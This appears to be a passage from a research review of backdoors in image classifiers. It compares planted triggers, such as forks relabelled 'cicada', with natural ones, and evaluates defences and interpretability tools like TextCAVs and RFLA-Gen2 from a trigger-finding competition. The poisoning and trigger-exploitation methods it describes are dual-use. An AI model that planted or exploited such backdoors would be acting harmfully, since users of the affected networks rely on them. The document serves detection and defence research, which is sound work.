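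Reese and colleagues illustrate ordinary features with a hypothetical network that sorts aerial photographs by type of facility. Schools often have a soccer field and military bases seldom do, so the network may classify a base with a soccer field as a school. Someone could then disguise a base by building a soccer field on it. The link is accidental, like the one between feeders and hummingbirds, and can be used without optimising a pattern.

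They propose measuring such a link by comparing error rates within one class $y$:

$$P(\text{error}\mid\text{feature},\,y)-P(\text{error}\mid\text{no feature},\,y).$$

If the network misclassifies 30 of 100 bases with a soccer field and 40 of 400 without one, the difference is 20 percentage points. A standard test for two proportions gives a z-score of about 5.2, far more than chance would explain. The method needs records of which photographs contain the feature, so it can't find a feature that nobody recorded. It also assumes that features occur independently. If bases with soccer fields also have more housing, the housing could be causing some of the errors.

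### What should count as a backdoor

Tao and colleagues use "backdoor" for any trigger that meets their four conditions, whether or not someone planted it. They compare such triggers to software vulnerabilities, which an attacker can exploit whether a programmer introduced them deliberately or by mistake.

Liu and colleagues want to distinguish planted triggers from natural features because users should respond to them differently. If a network naturally confuses juncos with hummingbirds, its creators have done nothing wrong and the user can keep it and allow for the confusion, but a user should not trust a network with a planted backdoor at all. Reese and colleagues prefer "natural vulnerability" to "natural trojan" because "trojan" implies intent. In their executive summary, however, they use "natural trojans" and note that an attacker can potentially exploit them like planted ones.

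Which meaning is better depends on the purpose, as with the yellow circle and the tennis ball. The two sides overlap, since all six people who wrote *EX-RAY* also worked on the study by Tao and colleagues. But the claim in the 2022 version that both kinds are equally dangerous is too strong. Someone who plants a backdoor can choose an everyday object and an unrelated target class, such as a fork and "cicada", but an attacker searching a clean network is limited to the triggers already in it.

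### Removing planted and natural triggers

There is some evidence that the remedies differ too. Liu and colleagues reconstructed triggers in five clean and five backdoored networks and trained the networks to give the correct labels when these triggers were present. When they reconstructed triggers again, the average size needed had risen from 19 to 97 in the backdoored networks but only from 25.8 to 60.2 in the clean ones, which also lost more accuracy (2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.0). They describe the experiment as a source of initial insights.

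In *Training with More Confidence* (2022), Wang, Ding and colleagues tested NONE, a defence that works during training. They argue that a backdoor makes some units active for almost every image, so part of the network behaves linearly. NONE repeatedly looks for such units, removes training images that produce unusual values in them, resets the units and continues training.

NONE reduced the average success rate of the planted backdoors from 93.3% to 1.9%. For natural triggers in four clean networks, the average fell only from 71.5% to 40.8%, and accuracy fell by 3.9 points. The drop was smaller perhaps because a clean dataset has no poisoned images to remove and the network may need the same features for its normal task. All the planted triggers were artificial patterns, so the 1.9% may not apply to relabelled objects. NONE also failed against a large planted patch (20 by 20 pixels on a 32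 by 32 image), which still worked 99.8% of the time.

A defence may also remove a backdoor less completely than the original trigger's low success rate suggests. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) measured the average change that a planted trigger causes in a network's features. They then searched for other small changes to each image that moved its features in the same direction and produced the target label. After two existing defences reduced the original triggers' success rate to roughly chance level on CIFAR-10, these alternative triggers still worked on 63% to 87% of images.

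Abad and colleagues conclude that a defender can detect a backdoor without recovering its exact trigger, but that neutralising one trigger is not enough to remove it. However, if many different patterns can activate a planted backdoor, the one a scanner reconstructs may resemble the target class, and a check like EX-RAY could then wrongly classify it as natural.

Their experiments don't settle how planted and natural weaknesses differ. They applied the planted triggers to clean networks, found success rates near chance, and took this to confirm that those networks had no inherent backdoor. But this shows only that clean networks don't respond to those triggers, whereas Tao and colleagues searched each network for triggers of its own. The main experiments also don't report how well changes optimised for each image work on clean networks, so it is unclear how much of the 63% to 87% is due to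 the backdoor. Everyday objects weren't included in those experiments either, so it is an open question whether a network that no longer responds to forks would still label some other piece of cutlery "cicada".

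## Whether people can find the fork trigger with interpretability tools

A scanner may flag "cicada" as the target class of a backdoor without showing that forks trigger it. Someone then has to examine what the network responds to and name the object. Researchers build interpretability tools to help people do this, and the tools usually produce heat maps, generated pictures or words.

It is normally hard to tell whether an interpretability tool is right. If it produces a picture of thin prongs for "cicada", the prongs could belong to a fork or be an insect's legs, and in an ordinary network nobody knows which matters. Casper and colleagues planted the fork and the other triggers so that they would know the right answer and could count how often a tool leads people to it. The task also resembles real debugging, since the user has to predict how the network will treat images that ordinary test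 data may not include.

### Heat maps of images that contain a trigger

Attribution methods produce a heat map showing which parts of an image most affected the network's answer. Casper and colleagues tested 16 of them on a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19. Ten use gradients, which measure how much a small change to each pixel would change a score. The other six alter or hide parts of the image.

The researchers pasted patch triggers into 100 photographs and made a mask for each, with 1 for every pixel of the patch and 0 elsewhere. They calculated the correlation between each heat map and its mask. For comparison, they did the same with an edge detector, which marks sharp boundaries in a picture without using the network.

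Only occlusion, which covers one region at a time and records how the score changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average, and the remaining ten did not.

This test used patches because their exact position is easy to record, so it doesn't directly show how well the methods would work on forks. Casper and colleagues note that occlusion has trouble with small features, large features and sets of features, and many forks in photographs are small. The closest evidence on objects is from Wenger and colleagues, whose heat maps usually included part of a chair but usually missed a wheel.

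A heat map also requires an image that contains the trigger. If someone has a photograph of a fork that the network labels "cicada", they have already found the error, and the heat map can only help explain it.

### Nine ways to picture a trigger

Feature synthesis methods generate images that make the network more likely to output a target class, so they don't need an image that contains the trigger. Casper and colleagues compared nine methods, including SNAFUE, which uses generated patches to find similar natural images.

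TABOR extends Neural Cleanse with further penalties on the size of the reconstructed trigger. The adversarial patch method adjusts the pixels of a small patch until pasting it into photographs changes the labels the classifier gives them.

Four methods are versions of *feature visualisation*, which optimises a whole picture. Two maximise the logit of the target class, and two maximise individual units in the penultimate layer. In each pair, one builds the picture from waves of different frequencies (Fourier), and the other uses a CPPN, a small network that calculates each pixel's colour from its position and tends to produce smooth shapes.

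Robust feature-level adversaries (RFLA) are generated patches of the kind that earlier led to the idea of putting a traffic light on the bee. RFLA-Perturb, the earlier technique, makes one patch at a time, while RFLA-Gen retrains the image generator to produce many different patches.

For each trigger, the researchers kept the ten best pictures from each method. Participants chose which of eight options the pictures resembled, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A separate group of 100 people saw each method's pictures, and another 100 saw the pictures from all nine methods together, for a total of 1,000 participants. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the four objects and the average over all 12 triggers.

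| Method | Fork | Apple | Sandwich | Donut | All 12 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 1 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 18 |
| Inner units, Fourier | 6 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 12 |
| Target class, Fourier | 10 | 4 | 11 | 17 | 12 |
| Inner units, CPPN | 39 | 47 | 29 | 17 | 24 |
| Target class, CPPN | 83 | 69 | 25 | 4 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 90 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| RFLA-Perturb | 98 | 61 | 99 | 61 | 47 |
| RFLA-Gen | 1 | 96 | 100 | 86 | 42 |
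| SNAFUE | 71 | 97 | 96 | 45 | 39 |
| All nine together | 88 | 94 | 96 | 45 | 49 |

The tools were better at finding objects than their overall averages suggest. RFLA-Perturb, the best single method, averaged 80% on the four objects, about 50% on the four patches and 12% on the four styles.

Results for the same object also differ greatly between similar methods. RFLA-Perturb led 98 of 100 people to the fork, and RFLA-Gen led only one. If people had guessed at random, the chance that at most one of them would choose the fork would have been about 1 in 40,000, so the RFLA-Gen pictures must have led most of them to a wrong option.

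Showing all the pictures together protects against such failures, but for each of the four objects the combined set did worse than the best single method. Only 45% of people recognised the donut from the combined set, compared with 86% from the RFLA-Gen pictures alone. Overall, the combined set beat RFLA-Perturb by 49% to 47%, a difference too small to rule out chance.

Visualising inner units worked less well than visualising the target class, at least with CPPNs. Casper and colleagues suggest this is because several units together usually represent a trigger. Their selection of units may also have contributed. They doubled each unit's activation on validation images and kept the ten units that most increased the target logit on average. Doubling unit $j$ adds $w_{kj}\phi_j(x)$ to the logit for class $k$, which is close to zero when the unit is inactive. Few validation photographs contain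 a fork, so a unit that responds only to forks would have a low average even with a large weight.

Casper and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. CLIP's average confidence in "fork" never exceeded 5%, which is worse than guessing, even for pictures in which nearly every participant had recognised the fork.

### What the eight options leave out

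The options for the fork were car, fork, oven, refrigerator, bowl, laptop, faucet and stapler. The fork was the only piece of cutlery, so a person who saw some metal prongs could choose correctly even if they couldn't tell a fork from a whisk. The sandwich question was harder because all eight options were food, including pizza, omelette and waffle. RFLA-Perturb's 99% on the sandwich is therefore better evidence that it produces a recognisable picture than its 98% on the fork.

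Casper and colleagues acknowledge that forced choices can make a failed method look successful. TABOR's pictures look essentially like random noise to them, yet 45% of participants chose the correct answer for the jellybean style. The noise may have looked more like the correct option than the alternatives. A better baseline than 12.5% would be the share of people who choose "fork" when shown pictures generated for the same class from an untampered network. This would also show how often the tools suggest a trigger that isn't there.

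### Forks with plates

Training on the relabelled photographs may also have linked plates and food to "cicada", so a picture of a fork on a plate could show the trigger more completely than a picture of a fork alone.

The published results clearly mention a plate only once. In *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Moore and Shriver published the code of a method called FEUD and the captions it generated for each trigger. The caption for the fork is "there is a fork that is sitting on a plate with a fork". A captioning program wrote this, and it may have added the plate because forks and plates often appear together in the captions it learned from. The caption is therefore weak evidence that the classifier responds to plates.

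In the survey, 98% of people chose "fork" for the RFLA-Perturb pictures even though "bowl" was also an option, so the fork must have been more noticeable than any tableware around it. But participants could choose only one object, so they could not also report a plate. Casper and colleagues print all the fork pictures but don't discuss what else they show.

A more direct test would be to paste pictures of bare forks, empty plates and forks on plates into the same photographs. If the empty plates raised the "cicada" logit in the tampered network but not in an untampered one, the tampered network would have learned to associate plates with cicadas from the false labels.

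### A competition to find four secret triggers

The competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, had two parts. In the first, entrants submitted pictures or captions for the 12 known triggers and tried to beat the combined set's score of 49% in a new survey. In the second, they had to name the four secret triggers, using any method, with one guess per trigger and no list of options. Casper and colleagues report the following guesses.

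| Method | Lawn mower | Drum | Coho salmon | Punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trigger | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| Prototype generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

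SNAFUE did much worse here than in the survey, in which people recognised the four known objects 77% of the time on average. The two results involve different objects, and the entrant who used SNAFUE made only four guesses. However, one would expect such a drop if the list of options had helped the survey participants. SNAFUE can also miss a trigger that is among its candidate pictures. When Casper and colleagues added the four patch triggers to the collection it searches, only two appeared in its top ten results.

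Several wrong guesses make sense as ordinary associations. Boxing gloves often appear with punching bags, and barrels and baskets look somewhat like drums. A network without a backdoor could respond to these objects too, so a tool can describe the network correctly and still miss the backdoor. "Christmas tree" is a different kind of error. Christmas trees have little to do with punching bags but resemble potted plants, so the method probably found the right feature and the person misread the picture.

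### Keeping the real cicadas out of the picture

A method that looks for whatever produces "cicada" will usually find cicadas. Prototype generation and FEUD deal with this problem in different ways.

Prototype generation, by Tagade and Rumbelow, optimises the pixels of a picture directly, with few restrictions on what the result can look like. Stronger restrictions make pictures easier to recognise, but they can introduce shapes the network doesn't respond to. A separate term in the optimisation rewards variety among the pictures generated for a class, so that some of them might show the trigger.

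Tagade and Rumbelow previously maximised the logit alone, but found that the class's normal features then hid subtler ones such as triggers. They replaced this objective with cosine similarity, which reduced the problem but did not remove it. They expect the method to be hard to use at scale when a network has learned many other features for the target class.

FEUD first optimises a patch that produces the target class, with a penalty if the patch resembles that class. For the penalty, the user supplies five typical pictures of the class, according to Moore and Shriver, who took theirs from *Salient ImageNet*. A program based on CLIP then describes the rough patch in words. Finally, an image generator redraws the patch from the rough version and its description.

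The captions were accurate for some objects. The sandwich was captioned as a hamburger with lettuce and tomato, and the donut as three donuts in a bag. But the apple's caption described someone holding a blue and green object. Redrawing makes the pictures more realistic, but it can also turn a wrong caption into a convincing picture. The penalty sometimes fails as well. For the jaguar style, whose target class is a dog breed, the caption described a dog with a toy.

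### Subtracting what an untampered network knows

The two methods that found all four secret triggers compared the tampered network with an untampered one. The comparison removes ordinary associations, such as wings with cicadas, because both networks have learned them. Only the tampered network has learned to associate forks with cicadas.

TextCAVs adapts a method from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) that represents a concept as a direction in the network's features. To find the direction for stripes, a user collects photographs of striped objects and random photographs, then trains a simple classifier to separate the two groups by their features. Photographs of forks would probably show many plates too, so the direction for forks could also represent plates.

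Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, replace the photographs with words. CLIP represents both pictures and text as lists of numbers of the same length. The researchers train a linear function $h$ that converts CLIP's list for a picture into the classifier's features for that picture, and another function $g$ that converts them back. The training minimises the error of both conversions:

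$$\lVert h(I_\Psi)-I_\Phi\rVert^2+\lVert g(I_\Phi)-I_\Psi\rVert^2,$$

where $I_\Psi$ and $I_\Phi$ are the features of the same images in CLIP and in the classifier.

The classifier has no features for text, so the error can't be calculated this way for words. The researchers therefore also train $h$ and $g$ so that CLIP's features for a text return to nearly their original values after conversion to the classifier's features and back. After training, entering the word "fork" gives a direction $v_{\text{fork}}$ in the classifier's features without fork photographs.

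The sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $c$ is the rate at which the logit changes along that direction. In the penultimate layer, this depends only on the final weights:

$$S_{c,k}=\sum_j w_{kj}\,v_{c,j}.$$

If the fork direction is (2, 1) and the weights for "cicada" are (1.5, 0.5), the sensitivity is 3.5. The calculation uses no images, so a person can test a new word as soon as they think of it.

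To find a backdoor automatically, TextCAVs ranks concepts by the difference in sensitivity between the two networks:

$$D_{c,k}=S^{\text{tampered}}_{c,k}-S^{\text{untampered}}_{c,k}.$$

The table shows invented values for "cicada".

| Concept | Tampered | Untampered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect wings | 9.0 | 9.2 | −0.2 |
| Tree bark | 6.0 | 5.9 | 0.1 |
| Fork | 3.5 | −0.5 | 4.0 |
| Plate | 1.0 | −0.6 | 1.6 |

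In the tampered network, wings and bark rank above the fork, which could be far down a list of thousands of concepts. Ranking by the difference puts the fork first. The difference also shows that the link to plates has become stronger. Real values of this kind could help answer whether plates are part of the trigger, but they would not settle it, because CLIP's own representation of "fork" may partly include plates.

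In the published results for an untampered ResNet-50, many ordinary concepts rank near the top. For "bucket", the target class of the apple backdoor, the top concepts included diaper pail, laundry basket, watering can and flower pot. For "cellphone", the target of the sandwich backdoor, they included MP3 player, memory card and cordless phone. In a list from the tampered network alone, an apple or a sandwich would be ranked against all of these.

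Nicolson and colleagues also compared two networks that detect diseases in chest X-rays. They trained one on the full dataset and the other after removing patients who had a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, so that every remaining collapsed lung appeared with a device. All the labels were still correct, so this is closer to training on photographs of real cicadas next to forks than to relabelling images.

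For the biased network, 44 of the 50 top-ranked sentences for a collapsed lung referred to support devices, compared with 13 for the ordinary network. The ordinary network also associates devices with the disease to some extent, so a mention of a device is not enough to show tampering.

TextCAVs can only rank concepts on the list it is given. For the competition, a language model produced the initial list from the names of the ImageNet classes. Such a list suits everyday objects but not a patch with a particular design, which may be why MIT CSAIL ranked TextCAVs only third in the survey of the 12 known triggers. Errors in $h$ can also make TextCAVs rank unrelated concepts near the top.

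*Caption-Driven Explainability* (2025) describes another way to use CLIP. The method replaces some of the activation maps in CLIP's image encoder with similar ones from the classifier, then compares the modified encoder's output with captions to identify the concept the classifier relies on most. The paper's example is a colour bias, which is simpler than an object hidden among the normal features of a class.

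### Classes that a backdoor newly confuses

RFLA-Gen2, by Yun and colleagues, won the survey part of the competition and set a new record. Like RFLA-Gen, it retrains an image generator to make patches that cause the network to predict the target class, and it penalizes patches that resemble that class. It then uses an untampered network to help choose among the patches.

The comparison relies on a side effect of the backdoor. After training on spoons labelled "lawn mower", the network may also start to mislabel other objects that look like spoons as lawn mowers. As an invented example, suppose the untampered network labels none of the 50 validation photographs of wooden spoons "lawn mower" and the tampered one labels eight that way. This change would suggest that the trigger looks like a wooden spoon. A generated patch that the tampered network classifies as "wooden spoon" would then be a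 more plausible candidate for the trigger than one it classifies as something unrelated.

This may explain the guesses "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot", which are both ImageNet classes. The method probably has an advantage when a trigger resembles an existing class. ImageNet has no fork class, so the newly confused classes could be spatulas and ladles, or dishes often photographed with a fork. If they are dishes, the comparison would favour pictures of food. RFLA-Gen2 still found the carrot trigger, although carrots have no class either, so a missing class does not always prevent the method from finding a trigger.

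### Conditions that made the search easier

Casper and colleagues warn that planted links may be easier to find because they are strong, but the survey only partly supports this. The fork is a much less reliable trigger than the green star, yet with RFLA-Perturb, 98% of people found the fork and only 37% found the star. The comparison is imperfect because people chose from words for objects such as the fork and from pictures for patches such as the star. Still, a trigger that often fails in real photographs can produce a recognisable picture, perhaps because the optimisation can make the fork larger and clearer than it usually is on a table.

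The randomly chosen target classes probably helped more. A fork stands out among pictures generated for "cicada", but someone who saw one among pictures for "carbonara" might not think it worth reporting.

Entrants also had information that a real user would lack. They knew that the network had backdoors, and the secret triggers were all ordinary objects. The organisers' list of backdoors indicates that the target classes were public too, so entrants only had to examine four classes instead of 1,000. They could first try their methods on 12 known triggers in the same network, four of which were objects. The results show that a person can name an unknown object once they know where to look, but not how often the same methods would raise false alarms on a network without a backdoor.

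A clean reference network is easy to get for ImageNet because many networks trained on it are public, but a company that buys a classifier trained on private photographs may have nothing to compare it with. The company could train its own reference if it had enough trustworthy data, but then it might not need the purchased network. A reference trained on different data would also differ from the classifier in many harmless ways, and these differences would appear in the list alongside the trigger.

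Comparing a network with a reference network, even a perfect one, can't reveal links that both learned from the same photographs. If two untampered networks both treat a bird feeder as evidence for "hummingbird", the difference between them for "feeder" is close to zero. Subtraction helps find the planted link between forks and "cicada", but it would hide an accidental link between forks and food.
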